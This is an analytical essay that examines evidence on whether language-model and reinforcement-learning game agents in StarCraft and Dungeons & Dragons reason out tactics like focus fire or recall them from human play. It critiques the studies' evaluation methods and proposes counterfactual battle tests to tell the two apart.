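The system combines a language model with MARL. GPT-3.5 gives each agent a subgoal and writes the messages it sends to teammates, while the agents' own policies learn from reward over five million steps. A second term in the training pushes the policies to follow the subgoals. The feint appeared in MAgent Battle, a game in which teams of 40 fight on a grid. The full system won 78.4 percent of its games there, compared with 66.1 percent for MAPPO, a standard MARL method, and 54.7 percent for Li's system without the language model.

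Those win rates may well be right, but the only evidence for the feint is a single sentence. Li does not say how often it happened and provides no replay or record of the subgoals or messages that preceded it. An observer would have seen some agents move back and others attack from the flanks. Agents also retreat when they are losing a fight, so one has to know why these agents moved back before calling the retreat a pretence.

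The claim that the feint was "never explicitly trained" doesn't rule out much here either. If falling back happened to draw enemies into a bad position, five million steps of training would reinforce it, even if nobody had thought of a feint. The idea could also have come from the language model. In one of Li's sample exchanges for StarCraft, GPT-3.5 outputs a plan to lure the enemy and then attack from the flank. That is almost the same manoeuvre, and it is a very old one in military writing.

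Li ran the right kind of ablation. Without messages or without subgoals, the agents no longer encircled their enemies and tended to converge on greedy targets. A count of feints under each condition would have been much more persuasive, and without one the feint is best treated as an anecdote. The figures for removing subgoals are also slightly inconsistent, since the text gives a drop of up to 13 percent and the table shows a drop of 14.2 points in MAgent Battle.

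In the same paper, Li gives "focus fire" as an example of a message from one agent to another, but doesn't report what the teammates shot at next.

### Tactics in Dungeons & Dragons

In a Dungeons & Dragons battle, heroes and monsters take turns to move, attack and cast spells. As in StarCraft, focus fire works because a wounded enemy generally hits as hard as a healthy one. Overkill is easier to avoid than in StarCraft, because each player can see whether the last attack killed the target before choosing the next one.

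*Setting the DC* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents D&D Agents, a simulator in which language models play the heroes, the monsters and the referee. The models talk in ordinary language but must act through function calls that check the rules, such as whether a wall blocks a shot. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each played 27 scenarios. According to Live Science's *How well can AI and humans work together?*, the team built these from three fights in a published adventure, with a party of four characters at one of three power levels. Each episode lasted ten turns.

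Claude 3.5 Haiku came first on "tactical optimality", one of the six scores. Tactics that counted included attacking when an enemy was in range and moving to safety when injured (Petrova, 2026, *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points*). Automated judges scored the transcripts and function-call logs. ScienceBlog's *What Happens When ChatGPT Rolls the Dungeons & Dragons Dice* reports that the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.96 to 0.98.

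So the judges agree closely with people about what good play looks like. But their agreement doesn't show that the chosen action was the best one available, which would require playing out the alternatives. A model that had memorised "attack when in range, retreat when hurt" would score well on both examples, so the measure can't distinguish recalled tactics from reasoned ones.

The mistakes are more informative. ScienceBlog reports that models sometimes checked an enemy's health, learned that it was already dead, and still didn't switch to a living one. Other mistakes had more to do with style. UC San Diego's *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls* describes paladins (holy knights) making heroic speeches as they stepped into the line of fire. The researchers don't know why, but paladins tend to behave this way in stories. The models also had a reason to do so, because staying in character was another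 of the six scores.

*DungeonBench* (Ismayilov, Kara and Oktay, 2026) measures play by its results. At each decision, a program lists every legal option and the model picks one by its identifier. There are around 50 options on average, and occasionally more than a thousand. The model controls the whole party, while a fixed heuristic program runs the enemies. The prompt includes the instruction to "use your understanding of D&D tactics" but names no tactic, and the model can look up any spell, attack or monster trait.

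Five models each played 20 kinds of fight three times.

| Model | Single fights won | Linked days cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 2 of 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 72% | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 68% | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 1 of 5 |

A log from one of these fights shows focus fire. A cleric hits a wyvern (a kind of dragon) with Guiding Bolt, a spell that makes the next attack on the same target more likely to hit. This gives the ranger a specific reason to choose the wyvern. Two rounds later the ranger strikes it three times, taking it from 39 health to 12, and a wizard kills it. The party changes targets as soon as the wyvern dies, with two characters attacking a manticore and two attacking an air elemental. In the same log, a Fireball hits an obstacle and harms nobody.

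### Winning fights and clearing days

A "day" in DungeonBench is a series of three to five fights. Wounds and spent spells carry over between fights, and the party gets only one or two short rests. The models know in advance which fights are coming. They must win every fight to clear a day, and the best models did so on two days out of five. Ismayilov and colleagues interpret the gap between the two tracks as a sign that good local tactics don't translate to longer planning.

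However, much of the gap arises because the chance of losing compounds over several fights. Suppose a model wins 82 percent of single fights and has the same chance in every fight of a day, with no lasting wounds or missing spells. It would clear a three-fight day with probability 0.82³, or about 55 percent, a four-fight day 45 percent of the time and a five-fight day 37 percent. The benchmark has three days with three fights, one with four and one with five, so this model would clear about 2.5 days on average, only slightly more than two. The fights aren't actually equally hard or independent, but the calculation shows that the headline numbers alone can't establish a planning failure.

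On one day, Kestrel Approach, every model failed with its party in good health, so running out of resources can't have been the cause. The day opens with West Tower, a fight the enemy can win by securing an objective on the map. Models also lost West Tower when it was run as a single fight, often before taking serious damage, so the failures that day probably came from weak play within the fight. On other days, models won several fights and then lost near the end, which fits poor management of resources across fights better. Replaying those last fights with a fully rested party would show how much the earlier use of resources contributed to the losses.

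JEV-Star showed the opposite pattern, doing well at planning over a quarter of an hour but badly at choosing each unit's next action. The combined system lost 98 of its 105 small battles but won all four of its full games against StarCraft's non-cheating built-in opponents, including two at their highest level.

The scaffold explains some of this. In full games, JEV chooses broad commands such as "attack", and ordinary code directs the units. The scaffold also enforces GPT-6's plan. A new base costs 400 minerals, and when the plan includes one, the scaffold removes less important purchases from JEV's options until there is enough money. On its own, JEV kept buying whatever it could afford. In a 20-minute game it never held more than 335 minerals, so it never built a new base.

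Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, found a similar weakness in full StarCraft games, where individually sensible decisions don't form a coherent plan. They call this strategic drift. To reduce it, they let the model retrieve moments from five games that a rule-based program had won. GPT-3.5's win rate at the sixth difficulty level rose from 8 to 15 percent. As with JEV-Star, some of the long-term planning came from outside the model that chose the actions.

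An agent can be good at focus fire but poor at wider strategy, or the reverse. Choosing targets well in one battle is no evidence that an agent knows which battles to fight or what to save for later.

### How much each system was given

The systems can be ranked by how directly the focus-fire tactic reached whatever chose the targets. AVA would rank near the top because its printed plan includes focus fire.

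| System | Tactical help | What chose the targets |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCurr | Practice battles that teach focus fire | A script or a trained policy |
| JEV-Star | Target priorities from GPT-6 | JEV, separately for each unit |
| Li's system | Subgoals and messages from GPT-3.5, then training | Trained policies |
| LLM-SMAC | Unit data, earlier strategies and battle results | A script |
| D&D Agents | Rule checks and messages from teammates | The model, turn by turn |
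| DungeonBench | Legal options, rules on request, a reminder to use D&D tactics | The model, at each decision |

In the StarCraft systems, most of this help came from another language model or an earlier call to the same one. The part that plans may therefore recall the tactic and supply it to the part that shoots.

LLM-SMAC offers good evidence that a system can fit its tactics to a particular map, because it discards plans that lose. But much of that fit comes from trial and error, and the script is fixed once the battle begins.

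DungeonBench is the best evidence that models adapt their choices to the situation as a battle unfolds. Its fights differ widely, the model isn't told which tactic to use, and it has to choose again after every change. The main limitation is that the published results cover only language models, so it isn't clear how many of these fights a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy in reach" would have won.

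The same benchmark also provides some of the best evidence that models act out of habit. Of the 76 single fights the models lost, 25 ended with the party essentially intact, because the enemy won by other means or the party failed to complete its objective. In some of these fights, the models spent turn after turn on attacks and movement of little value. Killing enemies is usually right in a Dungeons & Dragons battle, but here it wasn't enough. A model that chose its actions for their consequences should have noticed that, unless it misread the objective or couldn't find a way to reach it in time.

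## Does play that looks human come from humans?

By 2017, some much simpler systems had arrived at focus fire without human examples or a language model. Yet when a language-model agent focuses its fire the way expert players do, people tend to say that the model has either worked out for itself what good players know or copied them. Both explanations assume that an agent could hardly arrive at focus fire any other way.

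### Learning the tactic from damage alone

In *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies*, Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues trained neural networks to fight small battles in the original StarCraft without using any human games. The networks received raw information about the units, such as health, position and current orders, but no calculation of what an attack would do. Their reward was the damage their side dealt minus the damage it took.

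It isn't obvious why this reward should lead to focus fire, since a shot does the same damage to a healthy enemy as to a wounded one. The effect only shows up over a whole battle. In the earlier three-against-three example, the focusing side would earn these rewards (leaving out the scaling for army size that researchers usually add):

| Volley | Damage dealt | Damage taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
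| 1 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 27 | −9 |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | +9 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 27 | 9 | +18 |
| 6 | 18 | 9 | +9 |
| Total | 135 | 108 | +27 |

If this side also spread its fire, it would earn 0 in every volley. After two volleys, focusing has earned less than that, because the team has wasted a shot on overkill and the enemy it killed hasn't yet missed a turn to fire. The benefit comes from the third volley on, when fewer enemies are shooting back. A learner trained to maximise only the next volley's reward would have no reason to adopt the tactic, but these networks learned to maximise the total over the battle.

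In this example, a side that destroys the whole enemy army earns a total reward equal to its remaining health. It keeps more health if it sends spare shots at the next enemy, so the same reward also favours avoiding overkill, and the learner doesn't need to be told about either tactic.

Usunier and colleagues found that focusing was the easier of the two to learn. In the battle of fifteen Marines against sixteen, a network trained by deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action, learned to focus its fire so heavily that its Marines bumped into one another trying to reach the same target. It won 13 percent of its battles. A network trained by their own method learned to mix focusing with shooting the closest enemy, and won 79 percent.

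Usunier and colleagues also tested simple scripts. One, which sends every Marine against the weakest enemy, won 96 percent of battles with five a side and 10 percent of those with fifteen against sixteen. The Q-learning network, trained only on the larger battle, won 96 and 13 percent, so it had apparently learned little more than the script's one rule. They suggest that a network can learn such a rule by relying on a single feature, such as low health, whereas avoiding overkill requires more than that.

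This network learned to focus fire without human examples, and it kept using the tactic in a battle it lost almost seven times out of eight. Reward, like imitation, can produce habits, so showing that an agent didn't copy a tactic from people doesn't show that it chose the tactic for its consequences in the battle at hand.

The researchers' knowledge of the game shaped the training. They chose battles in which they said focusing fire is a good strategy. The units chose their orders one after another, each knowing the earlier decisions, and the network could tell from its inputs which units shared a target. This made coordination easier to learn, but it didn't show the network which targets to shoot.

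### "Human-level" coordination without humans

In *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017) described their results much as Ma and colleagues later described AVA. They said their system, BiCNet, learned tactics "commonly used by experienced game players", and their subtitle refers to the emergence of human-level coordination. Like AVA, BiCNet learned without human demonstrations.

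BiCNet gives each unit a network and links the networks so that information can pass between units in both directions before they act. The basic reward is the fall in the enemies' average health minus the fall in the team's own. Peng and colleagues then gave each unit its own version of this reward, which counts only the units it is interacting with. A unit attacks by outputting a direction and a distance rather than by choosing an enemy, so to focus fire, units have to learn to aim at the same place.

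BiCNet learned to focus fire after only ten battles of five Marines against five, and it went on to win 92 percent of its test battles. Marines that had each learned separately won 31 percent. The one-line script that attacks the weakest enemy won 90 percent, so training added very little in a battle this small.

Peng and colleagues also say that BiCNet learned to focus fire without overkill. They illustrate this with a sequence of four screenshots from a battle of fifteen Marines against sixteen, in which some Marines move to the sides and the team divides its fire. The win rates are consistent with this claim, since BiCNet won 71 percent of these battles and the attack-the-weakest script won none. However, a script that sends each Marine against the closest enemy won 67 percent, and it divides its fire only because Marines standing in different places have different closest enemies. BiCNet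 may have learned how many shots a target needs, or how to stand in a wide line. Counting the wasted shots would have helped to settle this, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is qualitative.

The BiCNet paper left matches against human players for future work. "Human-level" therefore means that the tactics looked to the researchers like those of good players. Their observation may well be correct, and it is useful here because BiCNet had no human play to imitate.

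### An agent that did start from human games

AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the full game of StarCraft II, is a useful contrast because human play shaped it at every stage. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to predict the next action in recordings of human games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). According to DeepMind (2019), this taught AlphaStar the basic micro and macro strategies of ordinary online players. Imitation alone put it above 84 percent of ranked human players.

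Reinforcement learning then raised it above 99.8 percent. But this training still penalized AlphaStar whenever its choices drifted from those of the imitating version, and some of it rewarded AlphaStar for following strategies sampled from human games.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much human data mattered to AlphaStar in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, with a bot that does nothing set at 0. AlphaStar reached 1,540 with all its uses of human data and 936 with imitation alone. Without human data it reached 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent.

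Human examples were important for AlphaStar, while BiCNet could do without them, because the full game is a much larger problem than a single battle. To discover that aircraft are useful, a learner in the full game has to build the right things in the right order and then fly the aircraft well, over thousands of steps. Random experiments almost never get that far. A battle between ten Marines is over quickly, and the reward for an early kill follows within moments.

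If AlphaStar focuses its fire, it probably learned to do so from people at first, although later training would have kept the tactic only where it helped to win. Language models have also learned from people, mostly through text about games rather than records of individual moves, so copying is possible for them, as it wasn't for BiCNet. But the arithmetic of a small battle favours focus fire so heavily that an agent can arrive at it through imitation, reward or calculation, and we can't tell which from the tactic alone.

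Behaviour that doesn't help an agent win would be better evidence of copying. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, note that people often do things in games that have nothing to do with the goal. Their example is a Diablo player who draws shapes with the trail of ice their character leaves. A system trained to win would have no reason to do this, so an agent that did it unprompted would almost certainly have learned it from people.

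AVA's plan calls the tactic by the name players use, and by the same reasoning, that is better evidence of a human source than the shots are. But the name could have come from people even if the decision to use the tactic in a particular battle didn't.

### Who rated AVA, and against what

Ma and colleagues didn't rely only on their own impression that AVA plays like a person. They asked players to rate it alongside MARL agents, on three scales from 1 to 5:

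- *Game bug exploitation*, where a higher score means less exploitation. The main bug was in SMAC's scripted opponent, which heads for the place where its enemies started and stops if they move out of reach.
- *Reasoning coherence*, or whether the decisions are logical and reflect knowledge of the game, such as which units counter which.
- *Human similarity*, or how closely the agent's strategies resemble human play.

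The raters were a professional, two Master-level players, one player each from the Diamond, Platinum and Gold leagues (in descending order of skill), a novice and a spectator. Each cell below gives the average score for the MARL agents, then for AVA.

| Raters | Bug exploitation | Reasoning coherence | Human similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (3) | 1.3 / 5.0 | 2.0 / 4.3 | 1.0 / 4.7 |
| Mid-tier (3) | 2.0 / 3.7 | 2.0 / 4.7 | 1.3 / 4.7 |
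| Novices (2) | 2.5 / 4.0 | 2.5 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 4.0 |

AVA did better on every measure with every group. Ma and colleagues report overall averages of 4.4 for AVA and 1.9 for the MARL agents. The experts saw a much larger difference in human similarity than the novices did, though with two novices this could easily be chance. The experts also said that AVA's focus fire, formations and choice of weapons against armoured targets reminded them of professional play.

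Ma and colleagues report seven participants, but their list and table both contain eight. In a 2026 version of the paper, they add that each person watched ten replays, five of each kind of agent, in random order. Yet each rater seems to have given each kind of agent a single overall score per measure. Every average for a group of three is a whole number or a third, and every average for the pair of novices is a whole number or a half. Separate scores for each replay would almost certainly have produced some other fractions.

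Ma and colleagues tested for significance with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one kind of agent tends to rank higher. They report p < 0.01 on all three measures, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The test assumes two independent groups of scores, but the same people rated both kinds of agent, so a paired test would suit the design better. If every rater preferred AVA, the standard paired test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) would give p = 0.008 with eight raters but 0.016 with seven, so the miscount could determine whether the result falls below 0.01.

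Even so, the raters very likely had a real preference. The bigger problems are what they were comparing and what the scale measured.

#### The definition includes the tactics

Ma and colleagues define human similarity partly by the examples of hit-and-run tactics and coordination between several units. An agent that coordinates its units therefore scores well on human similarity by definition, so citing the score as evidence that its coordination is human-like would be circular.

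BiCNet learned to hit and run and to coordinate several units without training on human play. It might well have scored high for human similarity on this definition, so a high score may not mean that an agent learned from humans.

The reasoning coherence scale has a related problem. The raters watched battles, so they judged whether the actions made sense, and a sensible action can come from a retrieved list of unit match-ups. The experts' score of 4.3 is good evidence that AVA behaved coherently, but much weaker evidence of how it chose its actions.

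#### The comparison was with weak opponents

AVA scored 4.7 out of 5, but Ma and colleagues don't report showing the raters any human games, so there is no human score to compare it with. *The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (2010) recommends mixing real players in with the agents for this reason, and notes that people usually don't get perfect scores either. AVA's result would be impressive if professionals had averaged 4.8, but an average of 3.5 would mean something was wrong with the scale.

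None of the agents was a simple script, either. A script that always attacks the weakest enemy also concentrates fire, kills wounded units and wins most small, evenly matched Marine battles. Raters might have found it just as human as AVA, in which case the score wouldn't depend on anything specific to a language model.

The MARL agents were a weak baseline. In the 2026 version, Ma and colleagues gave them a better vision system and trained them for five million steps, yet none of the six algorithms won a third of its battles with three Marines a side, and two won none. But the ratings are the same as in May 2025, before these upgrades, so they most likely describe the older agents. Raters unsurprisingly found an agent that usually wins such battles more human than agents that usually lose them.

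#### Blinding may not have hidden much

The 2026 version states that the expert raters didn't know which kind of agent they were watching. The May 2025 version reports the same scores without describing any blinding. It may have left this detail out, but blinding matters because raters who knew which agent was the language model might have expected it to play more like a person.

Even blinded raters could probably have told the two sets of replays apart. An agent that wins by staying just out of reach while its opponent stands still is easy to recognize as a machine, and the experts gave the MARL agents only 1.3 for bug exploitation. Once a rater has decided that one set comes from a machine, the other will tend to look human by contrast.

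Raters' beliefs about AI may also have influenced their scores in other ways. *Navigates Like Me* (2023) reports a large study in which people judged whether a human or an AI was moving a character through a 3D game. Some people were better at this than others, and the researchers suspect that fixed beliefs about what AI can do explain the difference better than familiarity with games. So a StarCraft expert may not be able to recognise a human player from five replays.

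A small group of raters, including some strong players, found AVA's play sensible and much more human than that of the MARL agents. Their ratings don't show that AVA plays like professionals specifically, and they provide little evidence about why its play looks human.

### Comparing agents with people directly

A more convincing approach is to have people and language models play the same game and compare their choices. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. Rock-paper-scissors is much simpler than StarCraft, but the method would carry over.

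Wang and colleagues started from an existing set of games in which 411 people each played 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Each bot had a pattern that an attentive player could exploit, such as usually playing whatever beat its opponent's last move. The researchers then had four language models play the same bots, with the same points for winning and with prompts based on the people's instructions. Each model played 20 games against every bot, making 90,000 choices per model.

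People and models had similar results in some respects. Both did well against the simpler bots and worse as the patterns became more complex, and neither could beat the most complex fixed-pattern bot. The three strongest models won more often than people, mainly because they spotted the patterns sooner. Someone who looked only at the overall trend might have concluded that the models played like slightly better human players.

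To look beyond win rates, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. A program scored well if it predicted a player's next move and was simple enough for a person to understand. They ran the system separately on the human games and on each model's games.

The programs for people and models had the same two main parts. One learned which moves had worked well, and the other tried to predict the opponent. But the program for people tracked only how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash tracked what the opponent tended to play after each of its own previous moves, and the one for GPT-5.1 was more detailed still.

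Wang and colleagues then swapped the programs, refitting the human program's numerical settings to the models' games and vice versa. Even after refitting, each program predicted the other kind of player less well than that player's own program did. Humans and models therefore differed in the structure of their behaviour, and not only in matters of degree such as how quickly they learned.

Wang and colleagues call these programs hypotheses because a program can predict someone's moves without working the way that person does. The human program also describes an average player, and they think experts probably track their opponents in more detail. The study does show that players can get similar results by playing in different ways, and it offers a practical way to find those differences.

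*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* found a similar pattern when it compared nine language models with people in a networked Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which the group does best if everyone cooperates but each player is tempted not to. The model the researchers selected reproduced several features of the human groups, such as an early fall in cooperation that later levelled off. The match was less consistent at finer levels of behaviour.

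The closest comparison for groups in a fantasy battle game is *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups*, which draws on 985 Dungeons & Dragons games between people. Language models replayed seven human games, each with the same characters, opening situation and order of turns as the original. The seven games ranged from 69 to 502 turns and had five to seven players.

The language models' groups were less creative and more cohesive than the human ones, and asking the models to adopt personas didn't remove the difference. These results are preliminary, and they are based on what the players wrote rather than whom they attacked. But they suggest a problem with treating teamwork as a sign of human-like play. If language models tend to stick together more than people do, a team that always attacks the same enemy may be less like a human team than one that sometimes disagrees.

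### What a test of human-like focus fire would need

A good test would start by having people from several skill levels play the same battles as the agent, because "human play" covers a wide range. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe earlier research in which weaker players were statistical outliers when matched with experts. An agent that is claimed to play like a professional should play more like professionals than like Gold-level players. It isn't enough for the agent to be closer to both groups than a poor bot is.

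The test would also need battles in which people tend to play differently from a good strategy. Świechowski and Ślęzak point out that a game like tic-tac-toe offers too few choices to tell a person from a program, and a battle of three Marines against three doesn't offer many more. Overkill, which means firing more shots at an enemy than it takes to kill it, looks more promising. In StarCraft, a player can send a whole selected group against one enemy with a single click, but dividing the group's shots takes several. People therefore waste some shots because their hands and attention are limited. AVA gives each unit a separate order, so it could divide its fire without issuing extra orders. If it sent the whole group against one enemy anyway, it might be reproducing a human habit without the human reason for it.

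But the attack-the-weakest script does the same, and so did the Q-learning network. The test should therefore include both a script and a learner with no human data. Only behavior that a language model shares with people but not with these systems would suggest a human source.

Ties would be useful too. If three enemies have equal health and stand equally close, it makes no difference which one dies first, so any consistent preference must come from something other than the arithmetic. People show such a preference in rock-paper-scissors, where they tend to open with rock although no opening move is better than another. An experimenter could find out which target people pick first, then swap the units' positions and their order in the prompt to see whether the agent shares that bias.

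Researchers should mainly measure individual shots, recording how often units share a target, how long they stay on it, how much damage they waste and what makes them switch. They could then follow Wang and colleagues by fitting one program to the human choices and another to the agent's, using inputs such as health, distance and teammates' targets. If each program predicted both sets of choices about equally well, that would be much stronger evidence of similarity than a rating of 4.7.

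A program trained to tell people from bots would provide a second check. Świechowski and Ślęzak built one for a tactical war game, using both numerical and spatial data. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for an earlier method that used only numerical data. If a classifier like this couldn't distinguish an agent's battles from human ones, the claim of human-like play would be stronger. The human and agent games would need similar win rates, though, or the classifier might just learn to recognise who was winning.

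Human judges could still take part if human replays were mixed in with the others and the definition of human similarity didn't list the tactics under study. The judges should also guess which replays show a person, so that researchers can check whether the blinding worked.

If an agent wasted shots in the same situations as people and shared their arbitrary preferences, while the script and the reward-trained learner did not, human examples would be by far the most likely source of those habits. If it resembled people only where they played well, the test would not show whether it had learned from them or found the same good moves another way.

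## Which tests separate a reasoned tactic from a recalled one?

An agent that recalls focus fire and an agent that works it out will usually shoot at the same enemy. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a battle in which the familiar choice is a mistake.

The method comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?*, in which Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took tasks that language models do well and changed one rule while keeping the reasoning the same. For example, 14 + 27 is 41 in ordinary base 10 but 42 in base 9, because you carry at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned how addition works should do about equally well in both, while one that relies on sums it has seen should do worse in base 9, which is much rarer in text.

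In a battle game, changing the units' health or damage so that a different target is best should alter a reasoned choice but not a recalled one. Changing only the units' names and artwork should alter a recalled choice but not a reasoned one.

### Two battles in which the usual choice is a mistake

Suppose three shooters, each dealing 10 damage per volley, face three identical enemies with 10 health each. If each shooter picks a different enemy, all three enemies die in one volley. If the whole team fires at one enemy at a time, it wastes two of its three shots in the first volley and needs three volleys to finish.

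Running this battle at several levels of health is more informative than running it at one. The table shows how many enemy shots the team takes if both sides fire at the same time and the team is tough enough to survive.

| Enemy health | Everyone on one enemy | One shooter per enemy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

When each enemy has 20 health, the best plan combines focused and spread fire. Two shooters kill one enemy while the third wounds another, and in the next volley one shooter finishes the wounded enemy while the other two kill the last. An agent that always focuses its fire chooses the best plan only when enemies have 30 health, and one that always spreads its fire does so only when they have 10.

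Getting all three right would be good evidence that an agent is responding to the numbers. But "avoid overkill" is also standard advice among players, so the agent could be recalling that exception along with the tactic.

A different battle tests another familiar rule, to attack the weakest enemy first. A team shoots before its enemies and deals 10 damage per round, all to one target. Enemy X has 10 health and deals 2 damage per round. Enemy Y has 20 health and deals 12.

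| Round | Damage taken if X dies first | Damage taken if Y dies first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (X dies, Y shoots) | 14 (both shoot) |
| 2 | 12 (Y is wounded but shoots) | 2 (Y dies, X shoots) |
| 3 | 0 (Y dies) | 0 (X dies) |
| Total | 24 | 16 |

A team with 20 health loses if it attacks the weaker enemy first and wins with 4 health left if it attacks the stronger one first. The team focuses its fire either way, so this battle tests how an agent picks its target, not whether it concentrates its attacks.

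An agent could still pass by recalling different advice, to kill the most dangerous enemy first. The experimenter can check this by lowering Y's damage per round from 12 to 3. Y is still the more dangerous enemy, but killing X first now results in 6 damage taken, compared with 7 for killing Y first. If Y deals *y* damage per round, the totals are 2*y* for killing X first and *y* + 4 for killing Y first. These are equal when *y* is 4, so an agent that works out the consequences should attack X first below 4 and Y first above it. An agent that follows "weakest first" never switches, and one that follows "most dangerous first" switches at 2, where Y starts to deal more damage than X.

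### The best order of targets

*On the Complexity of Two-Player Attrition Games Played on Graphs* (Furtak and Buro, 2010) proves the general rule for one attacker against many enemies. Each enemy's score is the damage it deals per round divided by the number of rounds needed to kill it, and the attacker should target the enemy with the highest score first. X scores 2/1 = 2 and Y scores 12/2 = 6, so Y should die first. If Y deals only 3 damage, it scores 3/2 = 1.5, so X should die first.

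The proof works by swapping neighbours in the order. Suppose two enemies deal a₁ and a₂ damage per round and take t₁ and t₂ rounds to kill, and that everyone fires at once. The damage taken is

a₁t₁ + a₂(t₁ + t₂) if enemy 1 dies first, and

a₂t₂ + a₁(t₁ + t₂) if enemy 2 dies first.

The first total is smaller when a₂t₁ < a₁t₂, which is the same as a₁/t₁ > a₂/t₂. The swap doesn't affect any other enemy, because the pair takes t₁ + t₂ rounds to kill in either order. Repeating these swaps sorts the whole list. If the attacker shoots first, as in the X-and-Y battle, each enemy loses its last shot whatever the order, so the comparison doesn't change.

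Furtak and Buro also proved that the lone attacker never gains by switching targets before the current one is dead. Shots fired at another enemy in the meantime only delay the first kill.

The rule applies only to one attacker, or to a team that has to act as one, so it doesn't cover the battle with three shooters, where the team may do better by splitting its fire. It also assumes that the attacker can always reach every enemy and will survive the fight. If the attacker is going to die, it has to decide which enemies to kill in the time it has left. Furtak and Buro showed that this is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable goods that fit in a bag of limited size. No known method solves every large case quickly. When both sides have several units, a side has to randomize its attacks in some battles, even small ones, so that the opponent can't anticipate them.

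An agent that follows the rule may have read about it. *Fast Heuristic Search for RTS Game Combat Scenarios* (Churchill, Saffidine and Buro, 2012) describes several scripts for controlling units, including one that attacks the enemy with the highest ratio of damage to health. Another does the same but skips any enemy already targeted by enough shots to kill it. This no-overkill script would choose correctly in all the battles above, including the one in which the enemies have 20 health.

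To catch an agent that has memorised even this script, an experimenter would have to change a rule that the script depends on. Suppose the three enemies have 30 health each, the team shoots first, and any enemy that is hit misses its next shot. With one shooter per enemy, no enemy ever fires, and all three die in the third volley. If the whole team focuses on one enemy at a time, the enemies fire three shots in total. The no-overkill script would still focus, because it cannot represent the new rule. Some existing games already let a hit interrupt an attack, so inventing several unusual rules would be better than relying on this one.

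### The same problem without a battle

The X-and-Y battle can also be written as an office problem. A clerk processes 10 pages a day. The Dorn file has 10 pages and the Vesk file has 20. At the end of each day, the office pays 2 crowns if the Dorn file is unfinished and 12 crowns if the Vesk file is unfinished. Partly finishing a file does not reduce its fee. Which file should the clerk finish first?

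The answer is Vesk, at a cost of 16 crowns instead of 24. The problem uses the same numbers as the battle, but nothing in it suggests StarCraft. A half-finished file costs as much as an untouched one, just as a wounded unit shoots as hard as a healthy one.

The explanations predict different results on these tests. In the supplied-tactic case, for example, the prompt might contain the advice "attack the weakest enemy first, all together".

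| Test | Supplied tactic | Recalled tactic | Reasoned tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three enemies with 10 health | All on one | Probably all on one | One shooter each |
| Y deals 12 damage | X first | Probably X first | Y first |
| Y deals 3 damage | X first | Probably X first | X first |
| Hits interrupt attacks | All on one | Probably all on one | One shooter each |
| Dorn and Vesk | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Vesk first |

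(A common cause predicts agreement among agents that choose separately. It doesn't predict which enemy they agree on unless we know what cue they share.)

The word "probably" matters because an agent might recall "most dangerous first" or "avoid overkill" instead. The experimenter should therefore compare the agent's answers across versions. An agent that picks X at every value of *y* is following a fixed preference, whatever its source. To test whether the agent took that preference from the prompt or recalled it, the experimenter can remove or reverse the advice in the prompt.

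Comparing the battle with the office problem also helps. If an agent attacks X first in the battle but finishes Vesk first in the office, it can evidently do the arithmetic, and something about the battle leads it to the familiar choice. If it succeeds in the battle and fails in the office, it probably knows a good rule for battles without being able to apply the same reasoning elsewhere.

An agent could also solve the office version from recall. "Do the quick job first" is common advice, and scheduling textbooks teach ordering jobs by their cost of delay. Several disguises would be better than one, since an agent is less likely to have a ready-made answer for all of them. The experimenter should also swap the names and order of the two files, in case the agent simply prefers whichever is listed first.

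A brief search turned up no published test that separates reasoned from recalled focus fire in language models, so the best available evidence comes from other games and tasks.

### Failing the test or misunderstanding it

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. The models usually beat chance under the changed rules but did much worse than under the normal ones. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2 percent of the time in base 10 and 38.6 percent of the time in base 9.

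In the chess task, GPT-4 had to judge whether the first four moves of a game were legal. Its accuracy fell from 87.8 to 53.6 percent when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. That is hardly better than guessing, because half of the openings were legal.

The model may instead have missed the instruction about the new set-up and answered for ordinary chess. That would be an error, but it wouldn't show a failure to reason about the changed game. The students who kept pressing the wrong key in the experiment on habits may have made a similar mistake.

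Wu and colleagues anticipated this objection and added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer differs between the old and new rules. For chess, where the knights and bishops had swapped places, they asked where those pieces started. GPT-4 answered every one of these questions correctly, so a failure to register the swap doesn't explain its errors about which moves were legal.

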